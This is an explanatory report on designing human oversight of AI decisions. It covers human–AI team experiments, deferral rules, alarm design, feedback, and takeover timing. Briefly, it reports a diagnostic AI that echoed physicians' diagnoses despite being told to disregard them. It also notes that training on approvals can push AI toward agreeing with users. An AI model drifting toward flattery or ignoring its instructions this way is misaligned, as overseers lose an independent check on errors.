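The same AI also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists had the final say in both situations, but the AI's checks on their decisions were much more productive here than their checks on the AI's. Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% found a cancer, compared with about 1% of the recalls in which a radiologist disagreed with a normal tag.

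### What experiments with human–AI pairs have found

The largest body of evidence on whether a human final say helps comes from experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, roughly the gap between the two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

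The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. In the formula's terms, people made four more wrong overturns than catches per 100 hotel reviews, but 17 more catches than wrong overturns per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

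These experiments used AI that is now old, and the loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022–23 alone. But stronger models have not removed the loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 below the better partner working alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

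Peer review takes time, so even these results describe models older than those now in use. Newer models will more often outperform the person alone, and that is when the 2024 analysis found losses. But neither analysis weights errors by the harm they would do, and many participants were students or online workers whose mistakes harmed nobody. A hospital or chemical plant therefore can't decide who should have the final say from these averages alone, though they do make it unsafe to assume that adding a human reviewer can only help.

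Dividing the work between a person and an AI may produce better results than having the person review all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the newer analysis, pairs that divided the work did significantly better, compared with the stronger partner working alone, than pairs that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

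### Deferral

Under deferral, the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest for a person to decide. Suppose the AI errs 14% of the time on the 20% of cases where it is least certain, and a person errs 10% of the time on those same cases. On the other 80%, the AI errs 1.5% of the time.

AI alone: 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 4.0%

With deferral: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3.2%

This AI has the same overall error rate as the AI in the first example, where having a person review every answer raised the rate to 4.88%. In this example, a person sees only a fifth of the cases, and errors fall by a fifth.

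The result assumes that the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases where its confidence is low. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the deferred cases would be a random fifth of the total, and the AI would err on only 4% of them. A person who erred on 5% of them would raise the overall error rate from 4% to 4.2%. An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well its confidence identifies its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

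It also assumes that the person's error rate stays at 10% when every case is difficult and the cases keep coming. If haste or fatigue raises the rate to 14%, deferral gains nothing. The team should measure the person's error rate on the deferred cases, at the expected workload, instead of using an average over all cases.

A designer can set the deferral rule by hand ("defer below 90% confidence") or have a computer learn it from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built CoDoC, which learns a rule for medical images. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. From these it estimates, for each score, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. If the AI was wrong on 70 of 500 past cases in a certain score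 range and clinicians were wrong on 50, the rule would send new cases in that range to a clinician. The designer can also set how heavily CoDoC weighs missed disease against false alarms, which changes which scores are sent to a clinician.

With few past cases, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and most won't work as well on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. It also needs only the AI's scores, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product it can't modify.

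Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, whose screening programme uses two readers and sometimes a third. Using CoDoC to decide which cases to defer to those readers would have matched the programme's cancer detection while reducing recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. But these figures are calculated from past decisions by readers who saw the full mix of cases rather than a stream of difficult ones.

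Deferral doesn't help with every AI. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. To estimate the best result that any confidence-based rule could achieve with the two most accurate systems, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, but it still hardly improved on the AI alone. Deferring to a person has no benefit if the person is no better than the AI even on the cases where the AI is least certain.

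*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists read with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary deferral reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the deferral rule could choose between the AI, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

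A rule based only on which disease was in question did equally well. Much of the gain may therefore have come from assigning each disease to whichever arrangement handled it best, which is close to what Fitts had in mind. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader. The three-way rule also performed best on two larger datasets, but for those the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the assisted readings.

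At least one screening trial has tested letting an AI clear low-risk mammograms without human reading. cancer.fr describes the trial, which included 31,301 women and put each mammogram through both standard double reading and the partly automated process. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the automated process. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. The AI also assisted with the mammograms that radiologists read in that process, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of deferral.

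### When checking costs nearly as much as deciding

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an AI reports that one valve among thousands is leaking, an engineer only has to inspect that valve, but would have to inspect every valve to confirm a report that none is leaking. Zhu, Lu and colleagues call the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it "solve-verify asymmetry", according to a summary of their work in safeaipro's *AI human oversight*. Checking becomes the bottleneck when an AI answers quickly and a person checks slowly.

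*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes ten minutes, while missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. A minute of checking then has about a one-in-five chance of finding an existing error, which saves 590 minutes. If the AI errs at rate *q*, that minute saves *q* × 590/5 minutes on average, so checking saves more time than it takes only if *q* is above about 0.85%.

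If the reviewer practically has to redo the work, finding an error might take 50 minutes instead of five. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI errs more than about 8.5% of the time, so at those stakes an AI that errs 4% of the time isn't worth checking. In high-risk work, where a missed error might do as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, even the 50-minute search is worthwhile whenever the AI errs more than about once in 2,000 cases.

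When checking is slow, reviewers may do something quicker instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran only generic checks, so they missed hidden defects while feeling confident. When a proper check takes nearly as long as the job, it is often better for the person to do the job without seeing the AI's answer and then compare the two. This takes about as long as checking, and the AI's answer can't influence the person's.

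### Unknown rates, shared errors and rare catastrophes

All of these calculations need error rates, which are hard to measure. In the first example, 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 catches and 29 wrong overturns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It takes about 10,000 decisions, with 200 catches and 288 wrong overturns, to be confident that the reviewer is doing harm. Someone also has to find out the right answer in each case. In the German study, nobody could count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, so the share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught remains unknown.

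A team that has to guess the AI's error rate is safer overestimating it. In Lijo's model, with a five-minute search, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per case, including losses from missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is a tenth as reliable as it is loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking.

Error rates measured under one division of work between human and AI may not hold under another. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield and varied how the human and the AI shared the work. The combined results didn't always fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. Even a larger map could change how well some arrangements did relative to others. The humans were simulated too, so the study is a reason to test the actual arrangement,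 but it isn't evidence about real operators.

Errors that the person and the AI share cause a different problem. Suppose the AI errs on 4% of yes-or-no questions and a person, answering the same questions separately, errs on 6%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.24% of cases, and comparing their answers reveals every other error because the two disagree. But the same blurred image or faulty sensor may mislead both. If the person is wrong in a third of the cases that the AI gets wrong, both are wrong in 1.33% of cases, more than five times as often. The person then catches only 67% of the AI's errors, despite being right 94% of the time overall. The team therefore has to measure *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the person catches, on cases the AI got wrong, because the person's general accuracy can greatly overstate it.

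Very rare catastrophes are the hardest to include. If an AI makes no errors in *n* audited cases, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 of the heater AI's decisions propose a setting that would burst the vessel, the team would need to audit about 300,000 decisions and find no such proposal. At 60 changes a shift and three shifts a day, that would take more than four and a half years, and nobody could retrain the AI during that time.

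Yet this rate could determine the comparison. If a burst vessel is as bad as 100,000 spoiled batches, a risk of one in 100,000 adds the equivalent of one spoiled batch to the expected loss from every decision, and a risk of one in a million adds 0.1. Ordinary errors that spoil a batch 4% of the time add only 0.04, so the choice between the operator and the AI would depend on a number that nobody has measured. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and this case needs one. The team can identify the worst outcome a decision could have and, where possible, prevent both the operator and the AI from causing it, as the heater's fixed emergency cut-off does.

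## Designing the feedback that people and AI give each other

An operator with the final say over a heater setting can correct it only after realizing that it is wrong. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that trouble with automation usually starts when operators don't notice that something is wrong. Norman accepted Bainbridge's account of what goes wrong when operators have to take over, but blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. The automation of the time could do a person's moment-to-moment work but was not intelligent enough to keep that person informed about it.

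### Norman's argument

A captain can hand over the flying to an autopilot or to the first officer. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot turns the control wheel a little further to keep the aircraft steady, and the crew may not notice. The first officer would make the same correction but would probably also mention having to correct more and more, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

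The 1985 China Airlines flight resembled the autopilot case in this thought experiment. The autopilot compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it reached its limit, and the crew then had no time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled into a dive. Another airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and its autopilot kept the aircraft level by holding the wheel to one side. That crew found the leak because the flight engineer saw the fuel level falling in a tank that should not have been feeding the engines, and mentioned it.

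Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, after its captain became incapacitated during the landing, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered anyway.

Each crew had the information it needed, but displaying information is not enough if nothing draws attention to it. The wheel was in an unusual position in the first two cases, and the Cape Cod aircraft was descending too steeply and too fast. Norman later took part in a simulator replay of the fuel leak, and the flight engineer missed the turned wheel again despite having read the report of the original incident.

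Better feedback would very probably have prevented the dive. As an invented example, suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel up to 20 degrees, normally needs no more than 2, and has to add one degree a minute as an engine fails. A message at 5 degrees would give the crew 15 minutes before the autopilot reached its limit, whereas a message at the limit would give them no time.

The Cape Cod crash is a less convincing example, because feedback can show a first officer that the captain is not responding, but the first officer may still be unwilling to take over from a senior colleague. Norman thought that proper callouts and replies would have revealed the captain's condition, and they might have. But when United Airlines had captains feign incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and first officers were noticeably reluctant to take control.

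Feedback also cannot help when a vessel reaches its pressure limit in 45 seconds and the operator needs 50, or restore a skill the operator has lost. It also depends on somebody paying attention. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman described the original paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. That account is closer to Bainbridge's position than the paper itself was. The argument about feedback is strongest for faults that develop slowly while the automation compensates for them.

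Norman also argued convincingly that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that holds a pressure is finished once it does, so the team has to specify feedback as a separate requirement. In 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that could comment sensibly on faults its designers had not foreseen. Current language models can often describe an unexpected discrepancy in plain words, which makes it more important to decide which remarks justify an interruption. Norman had already warned against automation that behaves like a nagging "back-seat driver".

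### Choosing what to show

The team can start with the decisions allocated to a person. For each decision, it lists what the person must perceive, what they must understand about it, and what they must predict. These are the three levels of situation awareness in Endsley's 1995 theory.

The person also has to know what the AI is doing. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) therefore proposes three matching levels of information about the AI. The first covers its current state, goals and proposed action. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third covers the outcome it forecasts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in that forecast.

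For the heater, the operator decides whether to approve large changes. If the AI proposes a large increase, the two lists might look like this:

| Level | What the operator must know about the vessel | What the AI must show about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The pressure, its recent trend and the present heater setting | The proposed setting, the pressure it is aiming for and any sensor it has ignored |
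| Understand | Why the pressure is low, such as a cold delivery of liquid or an open valve | The cause it has inferred and the limits it applied, such as a maximum rate of heating |
| Predict | Where the pressure will go with and without the change | Both forecasts, with a range for each, and whether conditions resemble its training data |

The lists will usually contain more than a screen should show. One way to shorten them is to ask what the operator would do differently if an item changed. The forecast's range stays because an operator might refuse an increase if the top of the range comes near the pressure limit, but the number of layers in the AI's neural network can be left out because it wouldn't change what the operator does. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed research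 that makes a similar distinction: developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. They also found that telling people about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance. Operators need that information even if it has the opposite effect. As Chen and colleagues point out, showing more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

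Information has to arrive early enough to use. If the operator needs 30 seconds to understand a proposal, the forecast should be on the screen before the AI asks for approval. A request that can wait should not arrive while the operator is dealing with a leak.

How much to show depends partly on the time available. Chen and colleagues don't think every decision needs all three levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough, and the reasoning can be shown later. They expect more information to increase workload, although a display can offset some of the increase by combining several items or doing a calculation for the operator.

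The channel should suit the urgency of the message and what the person is already doing. A trend should go on a screen that the operator can glance at, while an urgent message needs a sound or a voice, particularly if the operator is looking at something else. The control wheel in Norman's cases was a poor channel because it moved slowly and nobody had a reason to look at it.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing operators more about an AI system improves their performance. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators consistently performed better as simulated military systems became more transparent. But when Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies, the results did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found that better situation awareness tends to accompany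 better performance, but a display that explains the AI doesn't necessarily improve that awareness.

Feedback from automation can make a person's understanding of the situation worse. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated tasks at once while automation took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. In some sessions, the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions. The aviators' workload was higher in those sessions, and they understood and predicted the situation less well. They had to read the extra information on top of their other tasks, when they had the least attention to spare.

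Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information only on demand or in selected phases of the work. This makes sense for the AI's reasoning, but an operator who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask. The AI's current action and any sign that it is compensating more than usual should therefore be visible without a request.

### Alarms and rare events

An alarm draws attention without requiring the person to watch, but it works badly for rare events unless it is extremely specific. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of normal situations in which it stays silent. Suppose that an AI checks the vessel 10,000 times and that there is a fault in 1% of the checks. With a sensitivity of 95%, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 faults. The number of false alarms depends on the other 9,900 checks:

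| | 95% specificity | 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 16% | about 66% |

The first alarm has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, yet five out of six of its warnings are false. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because only about 17% of its warnings would then be true. Raising its specificity helps far more, but the gain depends on how common faults are. If better maintenance made faults ten times rarer, only about 16% of warnings from the alarm with higher specificity would be true.

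If the operator needs three minutes to check each false alarm, the first alarm takes up almost 25 hours and the second about two and a half. False alarms also change how the operator responds. Chen and colleagues name a high rate of false alarms as the most likely reason people stop using automation. An operator who comes to ignore half of the first alarm's warnings, without knowing which are true, will respond to only about 48 of the 100 faults. A less sensitive alarm that sounded for only 80 of the faults would do better if it were specific enough for the operator to check every warning.

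An alarm also affects operators' attention when it is silent. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it doesn't. When the first alarm is silent, there is no fault 99.95% of the time, so the operator has almost no chance to learn from experience that it misses one fault in 20. The operator may therefore distrust the alarm when it sounds but still rely on it when it is silent.

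Norman objected to alarms that respond to one threshold on one instrument. A designer could instead require two independent signs of a fault before the alarm sounds, or use a quiet message for a possible fault and a loud one for a probable fault. A continuous trend display lets the operator see a fault developing before any reading crosses a threshold. These measures matter more as the number of alarms grows, which is why industrial plants set limits on how many an operator should receive.

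### Whose opinion comes first

When a person and an AI both assess a case, whichever answers second may simply follow the first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 worked alone with ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could produce a summary that compared the two assessments and criticized each diagnosis.

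Two physicians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The average scores were:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The physicians who saw the AI first did score significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. Neither group did better than the AI alone, which fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI is the stronger partner.

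Seeing the AI's assessment also made some answers worse. In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. The physicians' impressions would not have revealed these declines, since at least 96% in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

Physicians also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases but only 3% of the first-opinion cases. A physician who receives such a second opinion may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation when it partly reflects the physician's own diagnoses.

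A hospital could keep the physician and the AI from influencing each other by running the AI on the case alone, recording the physician's answer separately, and only then showing the two together. The trial did not test this arrangement, which takes extra time and gives up whatever the physicians gained from seeing the AI's answer first. Keeping the answers independent is probably worth these drawbacks where a mistaken agreement could kill someone. The trial measured performance on written cases that already contained the relevant findings, so its results don't establish which order is safer on a ward.

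### Recommendations and support for reasoning

An AI can also help with a decision without recommending an answer. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, studied this with pilots who had to divert a flight, for example because a passenger was ill. Earlier interviews had shown that choosing an airport is one step in a longer process. During normal flight, pilots track the weather and the airports within reach so that they always have a second plan. After choosing an airport, they keep checking that the plan still works. A system that only recommends an airport in an emergency does not help with either of these tasks.

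Zhang compared four versions of a diversion tool by dividing 32 professional pilots among them. The simplest listed nearby airports and their data. The second recommended airports once an emergency began. The third gave hints throughout the flight about problems with each airport, such as a storm on the route. The fourth combined the hints with recommendations.

In one simulated flight, the AI's evaluation made Hanover look like the best choice but left out the heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendations than with the plain list. Pilots who had received hints throughout the flight avoided Hanover more often than those who received only recommendations, but less often than those with the plain list. Apparently, hints about the factors in the AI's evaluation can also distract pilots from a factor it omits.

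The recommendations did not save time compared with the hints, because pilots had to work out whether to accept them. In another flight, the recommendations sped up decisions for pilots who had also received hints. These pilots had already formed a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it. Zhang concludes that the AI should support the person's reasoning from the start and offer a recommendation only towards the end.

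The exact differences are uncertain because only about eight pilots tested each version, but the mechanism is believable. The result also suggests that the heater's AI could continuously show the operator which conditions are pushing the pressure up or down, instead of interrupting with a finished setting ten times a shift. The operator would then have some idea of the right setting before the proposal arrived.

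### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that people can judge whether it is sound. A common kind highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Zhang tested this kind with 200 people who read short biographies and decided, with an AI's recommendation, the profession of the person described. When the decision was easy, the explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong recommendations). They helped less as the decisions got harder, and for the hardest ones they tended to increase overreliance.

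A reader who has no idea of the answer can't tell whether the highlighted words justify it. This is a problem for deferral, which sends people mainly the cases that are hard for the AI and may well be hard for them too. In a second experiment, with 34 people and an image task, explanations had no significant effect. Both experiments used lay people and simple tasks, but Zhang's review of earlier research also found that explanations helped less often than they had little effect or increased overreliance.

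Explanations seem to work when they make the answer easier to check. If the heater AI displays "sensor 12 contributed 40% to this forecast", the operator has nothing to verify. If it displays "pressure is falling because the vent valve is open", the operator can look at the valve. Cao (2024) associates the understanding level of situation awareness with explanations of the model itself, but an explanation of the vessel will usually be more useful to an operator. Aviation regulators use the term "operational explainability" for explanations that serve people during the work.

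Displays of the AI's uncertainty have a better record. Zhang reports that they have repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on a recommendation. But if the AI is overconfident, the display increases misplaced trust. For example, if an AI shows 90% confidence in each of 1,000 cases but is right in only 750, people who accept all of its answers expect about 100 errors and get 250.

The team should compare the AI's displayed confidence with its actual results separately for each kind of case. The team could also replace the AI's own confidence figure with its record, such as "right in 150 of the last 200 similar cases". The display should distinguish a doubtful measurement from an unfamiliar situation, because the operator can repeat a measurement but may have to take over entirely in a situation the AI was not trained for.

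Even a good display may become less effective with use. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions each with AI recommendations and explanations. They accepted more wrong recommendations over time, whether they made all 50 decisions in one session or spread them over ten short ones. Some designers try to counter this with cognitive forcing, such as making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

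### Corrections and reasons for overrides

People must also be able to give the AI feedback. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a physician who disputes an AI's diagnosis. The system must let the physician change the diagnosis, and the change must take effect. A button that only sends the correction to the developer leaves the wrong diagnosis in the patient's record.

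Whether the AI should learn from a correction is a separate question, and the answer depends on the reason for it. A heater operator might reject a setting for any of these reasons:

| Reason | What happens now | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor is wrong | The AI drops the reading and recalculates | A technician checks the sensor |
| The AI lacks a fact, such as a cold delivery due in ten minutes | The operator enters the fact or chooses the setting | The developer considers adding it as an input |
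| The operator wants this batch to heat slowly | The AI follows the preference for this batch | Nothing; the AI does not learn from it |
| The AI chose badly with the information it had | The operator's setting stands | An expert reviews the case for use in training |

If a pilot rejects Hanover because of traffic, the AI needs traffic data. A developer who doesn't know the reason could easily conclude instead that Hanover is a bad airport. Choosing one of four reasons takes the pilot a few seconds, and in an emergency the system can ask afterwards.

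Collecting people's corrections to a model is not the same as overseeing it. Wilson and colleagues point out that learning loops, in which human feedback improves a model, were not designed for oversight. They also think that systems that learn interactively from their users are far from ready for decisions with serious consequences.

### Reciprocal human-machine learning

Some researchers want people and AI to learn from each other. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes Fusion, a system in which experts and a model classified messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. They repeatedly exchanged feedback on the classifications and adjusted their understanding of the task. The researchers tracked how both learned over eight of these cycles. In principle, this exchange addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading knowledge, because the experts have to keep thinking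 about the cases.

*What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) describes a framework with an adaptive mode, in which people and the model learn from each other, and a stable mode, in which people oversee the working system. Each mode has its own control and feedback. The framework produced high and consistent performance in classifying text, but people classifying messages have time to discuss a case, and an operator with 90 seconds doesn't. In high-risk work, the safest way to apply the distinction is to keep the model fixed during operation and let it learn only offline.

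Learning from each other doesn't guarantee that people and AI improve. *Socioduality* (2026) lists alignment, divergence, stagnation and escalation among the possible results. The most obvious danger is that the AI learns the person's mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example made 200 good corrections and 288 bad ones in 10,000 decisions. If the developer trained the AI on all the reviewed decisions, 59% of the corrections would teach it a wrong answer. The 200 errors that the reviewer missed would also enter the data as correct answers.

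A second expert can filter the corrections. If that expert approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, 180 good and about 58 bad corrections remain, so the share of bad corrections falls to about 24%. That is still high, and when a true outcome, such as a laboratory result, will be available, it is better to wait for it. The developer should also test each new version on cases whose answers do not come from the people who supplied the corrections. Otherwise, a model that copies their mistakes will look more accurate.

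Everett and colleagues note that people may rate agreement more favourably, so training a language model on their ratings can push it towards agreeing with its users. A heater AI trained on approvals could likewise learn to propose whatever the operator tends to accept. The operator might see the drop in disagreements as progress, even though the AI would be becoming less useful as a check on the operator's errors.

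The pace of learning also matters. Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* describes devices such as prostheses, in which software translates muscle signals into movements while the user learns to produce the right signals. If the software readjusts too quickly, performance gets worse and the user has more trouble learning. The heater's operators would face a similar problem if the AI's behaviour changed every night. Scheduled updates, with examples of where the new version acts differently, would give operators a chance to adjust their expectations before having to rely on them.

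## Planning overrides and the transfer of control

Feedback can show an operator that the AI is making a mistake, but the operator also needs a way to correct it and enough time to do so. Sometimes it is enough to override the AI by cancelling or replacing a single decision. At other times the operator has to take over the whole task from the AI while the process keeps running. Gaube and colleagues rank such handovers as the least demanding form of oversight, below detecting the AI's errors. That ranking seems doubtful for fast processes, because the person taking over has to understand the situation and act before a deadline.

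### Starting, confirming and abandoning a transfer

The team first decides who may start a transfer. The operator should usually be able to take over at any time. The AI should prompt the operator to take over as it approaches the limits of what it can do, rather than simply disconnect, as the autopilot of Air France flight 447 did in 2009.

The team also has to decide how the operator confirms a transfer. The AI should keep working until the operator does so. A hand on the controls is weak confirmation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. It reports that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly varies with the situation, possibly because the movement is a reflex. A driver may therefore be holding the wheel before understanding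 why the car needs help. The heater's operator could confirm by choosing the next setting, which takes more thought than pressing "OK".

If nobody responds, the system can repeat the request, call a second person and finally enter a safe state, meaning a condition it can hold without causing harm. For the heater, this might mean turning off the heat and opening the vent. A car can stop, preferably off the road. An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so the system has to land it.

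Garmin's Autoland can take control of an aircraft without first checking whether the pilots can fly. The aviation magazine AIN (2026) reported that it did so in its first activation in service, on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), they let the system finish the flight because of icing, mountains and poor visibility. Engaging first makes sense here because a pilot who is short of oxygen may not respond to a prompt, and one who is well can still take over.

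### The time-budget test

As with the heater fault, all the stages of a transfer have to fit into the time before the hazard causes harm. They now include the AI's detection of the hazard. Suppose a hazard matures in 20 seconds:

| Stage | Expected time | With slower understanding |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects the hazard and sounds an alert | 4 s | 4 s |
| Operator notices | 2 s | 2 s |
| Operator understands | 8 s | 12 s |
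| Operator decides | 3 s | 3 s |
| Operator acts | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 19 s | 23 s |
| Time left | 1 s | none; 3 s too late |

If a person needs 12 seconds to understand the situation, the designer can warn them earlier, give the machine the authority to act, or slow the process down, as with the more powerful heater. A car 194 metres from an obstacle reaches it in 7 seconds at 100 km/h, but in 14 seconds at 50 km/h. The designer can also combine these remedies. Liang and colleagues describe systems that start slowing down when they prompt the driver to take over.

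Even the version with a second to spare may fail too often. If the operator needs 12 seconds to understand the situation in one transfer out of ten, and the plant has 50 such transfers a year, about five will fail. The fallback also takes time. If an automatic heat cut needs 5 seconds to work, the AI has to start it 15 seconds into the hazard, before the operator would finish at 19 seconds. The team then has to shorten the earlier stages or accept that the machine will make this decision.

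### How long people take to take over

Researchers have measured these times most often in driving. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the same data, found only one average above 8.7 seconds.

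Those figures are group averages, but individual times have a long tail on the slow side. In one study of non-urgent takeovers, they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others without enough time.

Heavy traffic lengthens takeovers. In one experiment, the average takeover time for young drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic. Mentally demanding activities also tend to delay takeovers. Older drivers took longer than young drivers in one study (4.33 seconds against 3.61, when both groups had been reading), but another study found no significant difference. Drivers respond sooner when a takeover is urgent, but they also tend to overreact.

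Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From a selection of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended budget is 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Warnings given much earlier add little safety, and drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

The danger also continues after the driver's first input. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied real drives with systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision, at current speeds, was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve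 the conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter of the conflicts were unresolved after five seconds.

These drivers were already supposed to be watching, and many took over without being asked, so the figures don't show how someone would respond to a sudden request. They do show why the budget should include the time an action needs to take effect, as the heater calculation did. In the 20-second example, a further 2.1-second delay would exceed the one spare second. The figures should not be applied to a control room, where the operator may have far more to understand than a driver who sees brake lights.

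### When the machine overrides the person

A machine can restrict a person's actions in advance or step in at the last moment. A hard limit blocks an action whatever the person does. A soft limit pauses the action until the person confirms it, perhaps with a reason. For the heater, the designer might set a soft limit at 80% power and a hard limit at 95%.

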